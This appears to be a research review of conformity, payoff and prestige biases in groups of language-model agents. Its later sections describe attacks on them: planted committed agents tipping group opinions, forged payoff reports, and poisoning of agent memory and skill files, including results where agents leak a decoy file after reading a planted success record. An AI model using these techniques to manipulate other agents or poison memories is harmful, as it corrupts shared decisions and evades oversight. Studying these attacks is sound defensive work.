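Suppose everyone uses A until a share c of the population commits to B. The remaining agents, a share of 1 − c, are free to change. Let p be the share of the whole population that shows A. A free agent draws its three demonstrators from everyone, including the committed agents, and adopts A with probability p + D p(1−p)(2p−1). Only free agents can show A, so its share in the next round is

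p′ = (1 − c)[p + D p(1−p)(2p−1)].

For A to survive, some value of p above zero must reproduce itself. Setting p′ equal to p, dividing by p and rearranging gives

c/(1 − c) = D(1−p)(2p−1).

The left side is the number of committed agents per free agent. The right side is the pull of the conformist majority, which is greatest at p = 3/4, where it equals D/8. If the left side is larger than that, nothing can balance it and A dies out. An established A therefore survives only if

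c < D/(8 + D).

An established majority collapses when the share of committed agents exceeds a tipping point, which is 11% at D = 1 and 6% at D = 0.5.

When D = 1 and 10% of the population commits to B, 93% of the free agents still use A once their choices settle. If 15% commits, the share of free agents using A falls slowly at first, to 78% after five rounds and 54% after nine, then drops sharply to 6% after 13.

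The committed agents don't have to stay that long. If they leave after round nine, A still has a slight majority among the free agents, and conformity restores it completely. If they leave after round ten, A is down to 43%, and conformity moves everyone to B. To bring A back, someone would then have to plant a group of agents committed to A that is at least as large as the tipping point. The conformity that protects an established option against small attacks therefore also makes a successful attack hard to reverse.

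Proportional copiers (D = 0) lack this protection. The share showing A shrinks by the factor 1 − c every round, so the committed agents eventually win, whatever their share. With 5% committed, A halves about every 14 rounds. If the committed agents leave halfway, the shares stay roughly where they are, because proportional copying does not entrench either behavior. Agents on the German wikis copied roughly this way.

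Tipping to B harms the free agents if B is worth less to them than A. Conformity doesn't prevent this, because conforming agents copy the majority regardless of payoffs.

The model also assumes that every agent is equally visible. If learners count messages instead of agents, and committed agents post five times as often as the others, a committed group that makes up 2.4% of the population can supply 11% of the messages everyone sees.

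### Groups that lock against their own leaning

To apply this reasoning to language models, researchers need the response curve, which plots the probability that an agent picks an option against the share of agents it sees holding that option. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political, but a few were not, such as cats versus dogs. In the main experiments, 50 agents running the same model each held one of the two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw a shuffled list of the others' opinions under random names and had to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. It had no memory of earlier rounds and did not see its own previous answer.

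The state of the group is m, the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. It runs from −1 to 1, and a 60–40 split gives 0.2. For almost all models and pairs, the probability of choosing the first opinion fitted the curve

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures the pull of the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning, which is positive if it favours the first opinion. If β = 2 and the model has no leaning, an opinion held by 60% of the group is chosen with probability 0.69, which is a conformist bias. At β = 1 the curve is close to proportional copying when the group is nearly evenly split. The three-demonstrator rule at full strength has the same steepness at an even split as β = 1.5. A model that reads the whole list can respond more sharply than that.

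A group is stable when its members' choices reproduce the current split, so that m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If the leaning is weak, this equation has a solution on the wrong side, with most of the group holding the opinion that the model disfavours. As the leaning gets stronger, that solution eventually vanishes. It does so when the size of h reaches

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Below this boundary, a group can stay locked against its own leaning. Above it, the group always returns. If β is 1 or less, there is no locked state.

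At β = 2 the boundary is 0.27. An agent with a leaning just below that would choose its favoured opinion 74% of the time in an evenly split group, yet a group of such agents can remain stuck on the other opinion. At β = 4 the boundary is 0.54, and an agent just below it would choose its favoured opinion almost 99% of the time in an evenly split group. When the pull of the majority is strong, even a clear preference therefore does little to prevent a group from getting stuck on the opinion its members don't favour.

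One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Starting from an even split, groups running Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always moved towards self-identification. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some runs stayed there, and at 90% nearly all did. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the Gemma groups always returned to renewable energy. Groups running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, did not lock into either side of the gender pair.

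More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where locking is possible for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the region's boundary on 20 random pairs per model by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The boundary separated the pairs where groups stayed on that side from those where they returned to the other. Rewording the prompt kept the S-shape but moved some pairs across the boundary.

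These shares probably overstate how easily agents would lock when doing ordinary work. The agents had no evidence, no task and no stake in the answer, so they had almost nothing except the list of other opinions to base their choice on. The experimenters also switched off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models that allowed it. The opinions carried no payoff, so a locked group had departed from its own leaning but had suffered no measurable loss.

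### Tipping a group and then leaving

De Marzo and colleagues also added committed agents to groups of 50 regular agents and later removed them. On the gender pair, 35 committed agents moved the group to the disfavoured opinion, and it stayed there after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present. Committed agents made up 41% of all agents in the first case and 82% in the second, so these runs are better evidence of persistence than of what a small minority can do.

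To find smaller thresholds, the experimenters moved step by step from 30 agents committed to one opinion to 30 committed to the other, and then back. On the gender pair, the group flipped at a different point in each direction because it held on to whichever opinion was already established. Across models, the measured thresholds were close to the theory's predictions on average. De Marzo and colleagues report that for some pairs, fewer than 10% adversarial agents were enough to flip the group.

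The theory accounts for this wide range. Let M be the balance of opinion that regular agents see, including the committed agents, and let z be the number of committed agents per regular agent. With s = 1 if the committed agents support the first opinion and −1 if they support the second, the balance settles where

M = tanh[β(M + h)] + z(s − M).

The group tips when the solution near the established opinion disappears. Solving the equation for β = 2 gives these thresholds:

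| Leaning of the regular agents | Committed agents per regular agent | Committed share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 towards the established opinion | 0.40 | 28% |
| None | 0.19 | 16% |
| 0.2 towards the planted opinion | 0.04 | 4% |

A fairly modest leaning changes the threshold by a factor of seven. In all three cases the planted opinion survives after the attackers leave, because a leaning of 0.2 is below the boundary of 0.27. If the leaning towards the established opinion were 0.3, the attackers would have to stay for good.

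An attacker needs fewer agents than this if a ranking algorithm favours those agents' messages. De Marzo and colleagues add that an attacker can steer a single agent with no other agents present, by showing it an invented list of peers who all agree.

The influence of planted agents can fade once they are gone, however. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) ran groups of 12 agents that had to decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts and were told to match their partners. Committed agents that always dismissed alerts raised the average rate of dismissal among the others. Even after 30 rounds of this pressure, the average moved back towards its old level once the committed agents were gone. Individual groups recovered less steadily, and some temporarily returned to frequent dismissal.

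The two results are compatible. Magistrali and Shani used Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that also failed to lock on the gender pair, and the response curve they fitted was too shallow to support a second stable state. An operator may therefore be able to tell whether a group is at risk from measurements taken during a quiet period. Magistrali and Shani used the agents' behaviour before any attack to forecast the average dismissal rate under attack to within about one percentage point. Testing agents one at a time was less informative, since two alerts that a lone agent judged almost identically led to clearly different dismissal rates in a group.

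### Overturning a convention

For some choices, such as which word to use for a thing or which side of the road to drive on, no option is better than the others. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied such choices with the naming game. Two randomly paired agents each choose a name, and both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last few games and does not know that it belongs to a population. Even so, populations of 24 agents reliably settled on a single name.

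The experimenters then filled every agent's memory with successful games using one name, and introduced committed agents that always used the other. They tested both names as the one in memory. The "strong" name is the one that populations more often settled on when they started from scratch, and the other is the "weak" name.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong name | Committed agents needed to overturn the weak name |
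|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to that in both directions. Populations running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weak name without any attack, while those running Llama 2 70B kept the strong name until the committed agents were a clear majority. These figures are better evidence of how much thresholds vary than of how the models rank, because they come from one pair of letters and only ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3 70B.

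Questioning a single agent also doesn't reveal which name is weak. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose the eventual winner 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, yet all 40 of its populations settled on that name. The bias arose as the agents played. By their third game, agents with equally mixed experiences of the two names no longer chose them equally often, and repeated games amplified the difference.

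Following one's partner is the right strategy in this game, because agents earn points only by matching. The names are equally good, so a population that switches loses only the points it misses during the change. The game measures how easily a minority can change a convention. Such a change would do real harm only if the convention mattered, for example if it determined which alerts a fleet of agents treats as routine.

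A newer study by some of the same researchers suggests that a single threshold is a poor measure of safety. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculated the threshold for every pair in a set of eight names, using four open models. With a DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the population could switch the rest from one name to another, but switching them back took more than 63%. For a different pair, the two thresholds were 21% and 29%.

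Such differences can let a group that is too small to change a population's choice directly do it in stages. Suppose moving a population from A to B takes a committed group of 60% of its members, moving it from A to C takes 20%, and moving it from C to B takes 25%. A group of 25% can't move the population from A to B directly, but it can promote C first and then switch to B. Flint and colleagues found real cases of this kind, including some in which no committed group of any size could have made the change directly. However, fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate name reduced the total commitment needed. The experiments also dropped the old name from the competition after each stage, which an attacker could not count on in practice.

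### Does a larger group offer protection?

In the three-demonstrator model, the tipping point is a share of the population, so the number of agents an attacker must plant grows in proportion to the group. At D = 1, a population of 100 requires 12 planted agents and a population of 10,000 requires 1,112. A larger population is better protected only if planting each agent takes the attacker some money or effort.

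The pull of the majority may change with group size, and measurements differ between model generations. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, found that the pull weakened as groups grew for most of the models they tested. Beyond a certain size, agents could no longer agree in a reasonable time. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000. These figures suggest that large groups of weaker models are hard to lock into one choice because they struggle to agree.

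Large groups seem to be losing that protection. In the 2026 experiments on opinion pairs, De Marzo and his co-authors varied the group size from 20 to 500 agents for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 Mini. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed level or rose slightly, while the models' own leanings tended to weaken, perhaps because a longer list of other opinions leaves them less influence. Larger groups were therefore, if anything, easier to lock into one opinion.

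In the naming game, Flint and colleagues found that as the population grew, the threshold could rise or fall, depending on the model and the pair of names, before settling at a constant share. In small populations it varied widely from run to run, because a few chance encounters could decide the outcome. A test on a dozen agents may therefore give a poor estimate of the threshold in a fleet of thousands.

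### Conforming to be right and conforming to please

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. In informational conformity, a person takes the others' answers as evidence about what is correct. In normative conformity, the person wants to be accepted or to avoid conflict. An attacker can exploit informational conformity only by making a wrong answer look right, but can exploit normative conformity by changing who is watching.

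*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) looked for both in six models. An agent in a 20-person meeting had to vote on a question with no correct answer, such as whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave it a private preference for one option, and a few colleagues favoured the other. The researchers changed one sentence of the prompt at a time and counted how often the agent voted against its preference.

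Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot carried their name than when it was secret. The colleagues' opinions were identical in both cases, so their value as evidence cannot explain the difference. Telling agents that the vote would count in a performance review raised conformity in five models. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but responded strongly to the review. Five models also showed informational conformity, conforming more when told that their colleagues had seen the room and its lighting. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of these changes.

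The preference in this experiment was only a line in the prompt, so the agent lost nothing by giving it up. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models on questions with a correct answer, from comparing line lengths to science and logic problems. Each model saw seven other participants agree on the same wrong answer. On average, the models abandoned their own judgment for it in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. A fully planted majority therefore usually failed to sway them, which suggests that agents are much harder to steer when they can work out the answer themselves.

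The planted majority had more influence when it shared the model's group label. When Soffer and colleagues assigned the model to "Group Blue", it conformed in 16.4% of trials if the majority was also Blue and in 4.2% if the majority was Green, although the colours meant nothing. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of the colours to a few percentage points. In the theory of Efferson and colleagues, it makes sense to prefer the majority among similar demonstrators, because similar individuals are more likely to need the same thing. But a label in a message is poor evidence of similarity, and an attacker can copy it.

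People are much less likely to go along with a wrong majority when they have one ally. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, actors gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines. Participants went along about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time if one other person gave the correct answer. In Soffer's experiments, an ally from the majority's own group did not reduce conformity when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. When an out-group ally contradicted an in-group majority, conformity to the wrong answer rose to 21.4%. With reasoning, an in-group ally weakened the influence of an out-group majority, but allies made no significant difference against an in-group majority.

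A lone dissenter also does not reliably get other members of a group to voice objections they hold privately. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put 20 agents in discussions of norms such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts told 16 of them that they privately opposed the norm and four that they supported it. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the opponents made neutral or supportive statements in public. Instructions to fit in and hints that others approved explained some of this, but without either, the range was still 52% to 92%.

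One agent then voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else had them. Open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of discussions among GPT-4o agents, but in at most 26% for each of the other seven models. Telling GPT-4o agents that several colleagues privately shared the concerns raised the model's figure to 64%, while showing them an anonymous poll with 80% opposition lowered it to 25%. The agents were playing assigned roles, and the scoring counted neutral remarks as conformity. Still, the experiment shows how four sincere supporters can appear to represent the views of all 20 agents, and an attacker's committed agents could take the place of those supporters.

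### Information cascades

Agents can also get stuck on a majority's choice without any conformist bias, by reasoning correctly about what others know. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad, and customers decide one after another whether to go in. Each customer has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier customers did, but not their hints.

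The first customer gets a hint that the restaurant is good and goes in. The second gets the same hint and also goes in, which raises the probability that the restaurant is good to 0.845. The third gets a hint that it is bad, but still puts the probability that it is good at 0.70 and goes in. From then on, every customer goes in regardless of their own hint, so later customers learn nothing new from their choices. If the restaurant is bad, customers settle on the wrong choice in about 16% of cases, even though everyone is honest and reasons perfectly.

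Two planted customers at the front of the queue would have the same effect if the other customers believed they were genuine. Two would be enough however long the queue was, whereas tipping a conformist population takes a certain share of its members. But a cascade is fragile because it rests on only two hints. A later customer whose own information is more than 84.5% reliable would act on that information and could break the pattern.

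*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner that steers such a queue without planting anyone. The planner knows no more than the customers and can't lie or withhold hints. It can only pay to make each customer's hint more or less reliable, and everyone can see how reliable each hint is. A biased planner wants customers to go in even if the restaurant is bad.

The planner's most effective move is sometimes to make hints less reliable. Suppose earlier customers' choices put the probability that the restaurant is good at 0.60. If hints are right 70% of the time, a customer who gets a bad one stays out. If the planner lowers the reliability to 59%, a bad hint only reduces the probability to 0.51, so the customer goes in anyway. The next customer learns nothing from that choice and also starts at 0.60, so the planner can repeat the move. When opinion is moving against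 the restaurant, the planner may instead pay for more reliable hints, because a good hint must then be credible enough to outweigh the earlier choices.

Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played both the planner and a series of car buyers. The model planners mostly chose strategies close to the mathematical optimum, including making hints less reliable when that served their objective. When the car was bad, biased planners reduced the buyers' welfare by 40% to 50% compared with leaving the hints alone. Because the model buyers overreacted to hints that contradicted their prior beliefs, they needed somewhat stronger agreement among earlier buyers than perfect reasoners would before they ignored their own information.

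## Copying the successful when success can be forged

A learner with a payoff bias judges each option by the payoffs it has produced, regardless of how many agents chose it. This makes payoff bias the most useful of the four copying rules when the payoffs the learner sees are true. But one false result can be enough to mislead such a learner, so a strategic agent doesn't need to make an option look popular.

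### What true payoffs make possible

Payoff bias helps most with an option that is good but rare. Suppose only 1% of a population uses A, which pays one unit more than B. Proportional copying keeps A at about 1%, and conformist bias drives it out. Now let every agent compare payoffs with one random peer each round and copy that peer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−s × payoff gap)), the formula of Traulsen and colleagues. At s = 1, a B user who meets an A user switches with probability 0.73, while an A user who meets a B user switches with probability 0.27. If x is the share using A, each round adds

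x(1 − x)(0.73 − 0.27).

A passes half the population in round 12 and 99% in round 20, though no agent needs to know why it pays more.

Animals use this rule too. *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, a study of wild primates, mentions guppies that choose food patches with higher returns and capuchin monkeys that watch the most efficient tool users. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that payoff-biased learning is common among people, and they cite evidence that people copy top performers too much.

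When people can see both what others chose and what those choices earned, however, they use both kinds of information, though individuals differ in how they combine them. One sensible approach is to copy the choice that earned the most when payoffs differ by a lot, and the majority's choice when they differ by a little, since a small difference may be noise. Exaggerating a payoff will make such a learner disregard the majority, but only if the exaggeration is large.

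Copying success can harm a group even when the payoffs are real, if an option earns more at other agents' expense, as free-riding does in a public goods game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulated users who copied the AI set-ups that had earned more, and populations that played in larger groups ended up mostly selfish and poor.

### One false report

If a peer's option is actually one unit worse than the learner's, a learner with s = 1 copies an honest peer with probability 0.27. If the peer falsely reports that its option is two units better than the learner's, the probability rises to 0.88. A learner with a higher s relies more on payoffs, so it gains more from honest peers but is easier for dishonest ones to fool. At s = 3, it copies the honest peer with probability 0.05 and the dishonest one with probability 0.998.

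The damage then depends on whether copiers notice their own results. Suppose a share c of the population always shows the worse option and reports it as two units better. The other agents report honestly, and those that adopt the option find that it pays one unit less. Let y be the share of honest agents using it. The population settles where the agents that fall for the false report balance those that switch back:

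0.88c = (0.73 − 0.27)(1 − c)y.

When 10% of the agents are planted, about 21% of the honest agents use the worse option at any given time. If the planted agents reported honestly, the figure would be 6.5%. When more than about 34% of the agents are planted, all the honest agents end up with the worse option.

The outcome is much worse if copiers never measure their own results and pass on the false report along with the option. The worse option then spreads from 1% to half the population in eight rounds and to 99% in 12, faster than the better option spread under honest reporting. The theorem that imitation is unbeatable in many games applies to imitators that compare true payoffs, so it covers neither case.

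AI agents often learn about payoffs only through text. In the simulations of Gupta and colleagues, language-model agents read a brief summary of their peers' results in the prompt. A false figure in such a summary looks the same as a true one and takes an attacker almost no effort to write.

### When the top scorer was lucky

The top scorer can look better than it is even when nobody lies. Suppose ten options are equally good, and each score includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 above the option's true value. A learner with an equally good option of its own, using the formula at s = 1, would copy a peer with that score with probability 0.82, although switching gains it nothing. The average excess grows with the number of options, reaching 2.51 with 100.

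Copying the top scorer also favours options with erratic results. If one of the ten options has three times as much noise as the others, it comes top 31% of the time instead of 10%. Even if its true value is one unit lower than the rest, it still comes top 21% of the time, more than twice as often as any of the nine better options. Averaging 16 trials per option reduces the excess for ten equally noisy options from 1.54 to 0.38, but it doesn't protect against forged results, because an attacker can repeat the same false result 16 times.

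AI agents often turn a result into a written lesson for later runs, so the effect of a lucky result could last long after the run itself. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 models that had to choose between two tools for a routine task. Each model saw a log of at least 180 past runs per tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki set the outcome of the latest run to success or failure, had the model write a lesson from it, and gave that lesson to a fresh session of the same model.

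A lucky success with the worse tool did almost no harm. After reading a lesson from it, the models chose that tool next in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% after reading an irrelevant note. An unlucky failure of the better tool did more harm. The models switched to the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading a lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% after the irrelevant note. The rate after the lesson was 39% for Qwen 3.8 Max, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched.

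Some of these switches may have been reasonable, because a recent failure could point to an unfixed fault unless failures were known to be independent. The lesson raised the switching rate by about 18 percentage points when the log had no information on whether failures were independent, but by only 4 points when it included a statement that they were. Lucky successes probably also did so little harm because the log was long. One more success hardly changes a record of hundreds of runs, though it could mislead a learner that sees only the top score.

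### Planted successes in an agent's memory

Agents store records of past work because reusing them often helps. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), advice drawn from past successes improved performance on execution tasks by 9.0%, while advice drawn from failures improved it on search tasks by 14.3% and gave the best overall score. But an agent that reads stored successes has to trust that they happened as described and that they suit the current task.

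*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested how easily planted successes reach an agent. The test used DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running GPT-4o, with a memory of 110 records. Ten of these were planted, and presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as proven good practice. The memory system searched for records by shared words and by similar meaning, and gave the agent everything that either search found. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent received 48 records, 23 of them planted. Planted records made up 9% of the memory but 48% of what the agent saw. The test measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how often the agent followed the shortcuts.

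In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) measured whether agents followed planted content. Teams of three agents, all running GPT-5.4 nano, debated exam questions and shared a memory of earlier debates. One agent, working for an attacker, helped the team answer earlier questions correctly but left a false claim about a later question in the shared memory. The experiments used two memory designs. Basic memory kept the full debate record for each question the team answered correctly and retrieved the three records most similar to the new question. G-Memory, an existing system, also stored failures and drew general insights from past debates.

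The table shows the share of questions on which the team switched from a correct answer to the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. MMLU-Pro tests reasoning, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and MedMCQA tests medical knowledge.

| Memory | Questions | Attacker states the claim directly | Planted record, attacker absent | Planted record, attacker present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | MMLU-Pro | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
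| Basic | TruthfulQA | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| Basic | MedMCQA | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| G-Memory | MMLU-Pro | 2.5% | 9.9% | 22.2% |
| G-Memory | TruthfulQA | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% |
| G-Memory | MedMCQA | 10.5% | 18.4% | 39.5% |

With basic memory, the claim was far more persuasive in a record of a past success than as one member's opinion. G-Memory weakened the attack, partly because it retrieved a planted record for only 51% to 58% of the questions, compared with 87% to 100% for basic memory. On TruthfulQA, a planted record in G-Memory was less effective than a direct claim when the attacker wasn't there to point to the record.

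The successes in these records were real, because the team had answered the earlier questions correctly. The false claim had contributed nothing to them and hitch-hiked on them, like the useless trait that spreads alongside a useful one in *Model 4*. An attacker can therefore exploit payoff bias without forging a payoff.

Ahn and Chang also had another agent audit the debates afterwards and counted an attack as successful only if the auditor flagged nothing suspicious. With basic memory, this stricter criterion lowered the attacker's success rate from 32.5% to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro, but only from 79.1% to 67.2% on MedMCQA, where false claims are harder to spot without specialist knowledge.

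### Changing only the outcome of a record

A planted record and a direct claim differ in their source and their position in the agent's context, as well as in the success attached to them. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of success by changing only the part of a record that describes the outcome.

In each run, an outside agent sent the target agent a harmful request that would leak a decoy file if carried out in full. Han had placed a short record of an earlier, similar request in the target's memory. In one version of the record the target had refused, and in the other it had complied and the job had finished without error. Both versions had the same date and description of the request. Some runs included both records, in either order.

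Han tested four set-ups, all running DeepSeek V4 Pro inside the agent program Claude Code or OpenClaw. Three included a strong warning not to trust other agents' messages or follow instructions in them, and in one of these three the attacker also passed the request off as the user's own. The fourth had only a weak notice that the message came from another agent. Han ran each combination of set-up and memory 20 times. The table shows how often the target went along with the request, whether or not another safeguard then stopped it.

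| Set-up | No record | Refusal | Success | Both, success first | Both, refusal first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, strong warning | 10% | 0% | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| Claude Code, strong warning, request posing as the user's | 85% | 5% | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| OpenClaw, weak notice | 55% | 20% | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| OpenClaw, strong warning | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| All four | 40% | 6% | 81% | 41% | 44% |

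A single record of success roughly doubled the overall compliance rate, and a single record of refusal nearly eliminated compliance. In the payoff formula with s = 1, the success record had about the same effect as adding 1.9 units to the reported payoff, and the refusal record had about the same effect as subtracting 2.3. The file actually leaked in 67.5% of runs with the success record and in none with the refusal record.

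The success record also largely cancelled the strong warning's effect. When the request didn't pose as the user's, agents given a strong warning complied 10% of the time without a success record. With one, they complied 80% of the time on Claude Code and 50% on OpenClaw. In an earlier study, Han marked the memory itself as untrusted, and the agents refused every time despite a planted record of success. A warning's placement may therefore matter as much as its strength.

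When agents had both records, compliance returned to roughly its no-record rate in three of the four set-ups. In the fourth, which had the weak notice, compliance stayed well above that rate. The order of the records made little difference, so the agents weren't simply repeating what the last entry described.

The experiment doesn't quite isolate payoff bias, because the two versions differ in both the agent's action and its outcome. An agent that repeated its past behaviour regardless of the result would produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would also require records in which complying turned out badly or refusing turned out well. The record also described the agent's own past, whereas payoff bias usually means copying someone else. That distinction matters less when agents share a memory that doesn't track who wrote each entry, as in the system that Srivastava and He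 attacked.

Han also used only one model and chose the set-ups by how often they had complied in the main experiment. The results without a record came from that same experiment, so the extreme ones might have moved towards the middle if Han had repeated them. That could explain a few percentage points of the change, but hardly the gap between 6% and 81%. Han notes that the experiment did not test memory poisoning, because it did not examine whether an attacker could get such a record into memory.

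These results suggest that an agent's memory should record failures as well as successes. The DataInterpreter agent stored only successes, as did Ahn and Chang's basic memory, so their agents had no record of failures to compare with a planted success. But an attacker can forge failures too. Nakayashiki's models sometimes abandoned the better tool after a single unlucky failure, so a strategic agent might gain as much from planting a failure for a rival option as from planting a success.

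### When a record becomes a skill file

Some agents condense their records into skill files, which can outlast the records. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same 25 tasks in three ways. With the planted records in view, the agents selected a harmful procedure in 17 tasks. They did so in ten when they had only the skills made from those records, and in eight after the experimenters deleted the records. Condensing the records therefore weakened the attack, but deleting them afterwards removed only a fifth of what remained. These numbers are small and come from a single model, and the researchers used automated checks to decide whether a selected skill was harmful, without running it.

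Condensing records into skills also makes planted content harder to spot. A language model acting as a safety reviewer flagged 98.5% of the planted records but only 11.4% of the skills made from them. A reviewer is therefore more likely to catch planted content before an agent turns it into a skill. Ying and colleagues recommend keeping a link from each skill to its sources, so that deleting a record prompts a check of every skill made from it.

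Two defences were also tested on 15 tasks. Harmful skills got through in one task when a model reviewed skills before they entered the library, in none when a monitor blocked risky actions as the agent worked, and in two when both defences were used, though such small differences could easily be chance. Without either defence, the agents had selected harmful skills in 56% of a larger set of 32 tasks.

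Many planted records never become working skills. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested SkillJack and another attack on two systems that turn records into skills. The systems rejected the planted content in 24 of 36 attempts, kept only part of it in nine, and produced the complete harmful behaviour in three.

The paper's own attack did much better, with a reported success rate of 95.71%, using only records of genuine, verified successes. The behaviour in those records was right for the original tasks, but the resulting skill recommended it in situations where it did harm. Checking that a success really happened does not stop this attack, because the demonstrator's success does not carry over to the copier's situation.

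A harmful skill can also shape later ones. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that when an agent reuses a planted procedure, that run can become part of the evidence for its next skill. The planted procedure can then gain a history of real uses, which makes it look better supported.

### Testing a record before using it

Agents can test a stored procedure before relying on it, as the winning copiers in the tournament did whenever they performed a behaviour they had copied. Suppose a procedure is one unit worse than the agent's own, and each trial has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that ran one trial would wrongly prefer the procedure 16% of the time, and an agent that averaged four trials would do so 2% of the time. An agent that relied on the false report would adopt it 88% of the time.

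None of the experiments on planted records compares agents that test a procedure with agents that don't, so the evidence for this reply is indirect. In the closest comparison, by Ahn and Chang, once a team using basic memory had retrieved a planted record, it gave the attacker's answer on 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions, which agents can often work out themselves. On the other two sets of questions, it did so over 80% of the time. This gap supports the reply, though the sets also differ in subject and in the number of possible answers.

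An agent that can check a record may still not act on what it finds. In one of Ahn and Chang's medical cases, an agent acknowledged the evidence for the correct answer but still followed the guidance from memory. Nakayashiki's models could compare every lesson with the full log, yet some followed lessons that the log didn't support. Providing the evidence with the advice may help, since *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that memory does less harm when each stored insight links back to evidence from the original run.

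Testing also works only if the harm shows up in the result the agent measures. A procedure that skips data checks may take less time and look successful until someone uses the bad data. A skill that suits only some tasks will pass a test on one of them and fail on others. An agent therefore needs to test a procedure on the kind of task it faces and look for harm as well as success, which takes some of the effort that copying would have saved.

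## Copying the prestigious and the popular when standing can be forged

A learner that cannot test what it copies can still copy those whom others respect. This strategy, called prestige bias, requires no information about results, so an agent that wants to exploit it has to forge standing.

### Why standing is worth reading

Standing is useful because it can sum up what many people have seen. Lightner and Hagen (2021) review the argument for this in *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust*. A single performance is a noisy sign of skill, and learning everyone's abilities takes a long time. The respect a skilled person receives averages over many performances, and a newcomer can see it at once.

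Suppose one of two fishers catches one unit more on average, and each catch includes normal noise with a standard deviation of one unit. A newcomer who sees one catch by each picks the better fisher with probability 0.76. If nine people have each watched a different pair of catches, and their deference reflects the average of what they saw, a newcomer who follows them picks the better fisher with probability 0.98. But if only the first of the nine watched and the rest copied that person's deference, the newcomer still sees nine admirers, and the probability is only 0.76.

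Evidence that people follow prestige is mixed. Lightner and Hagen cite studies in which prestige tracked hunting skill among the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia, but knowledge of plants did not predict prestige among the Tsimane. They also cite experiments in which people preferred signs of success to signs of prestige when both were available. Their preregistered study asked 225 Maasai herders whether they would trust advice to move their livestock a day's walk away. The adviser was either a highly respected person or someone the herder knew from experience to be knowledgeable. Respect did not produce the extra trust the theory predicted. The test was demanding because prestige is supposed to substitute for first-hand evidence of an adviser's knowledge, and herders in the comparison group already had that evidence.

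### How a lead grows

Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, model what happens when learners consider both success and prestige. In each generation, N learners choose demonstrators from the previous generation, one learner after another. The chance that the next learner picks a given demonstrator is proportional to

a × success + (1 − a) × earlier copiers,

where success is a score for the demonstrator's trait, and a (they write α) is the weight that learners give it, from 0 to 1. Prestige here is simply the number of learners who have already picked that demonstrator.

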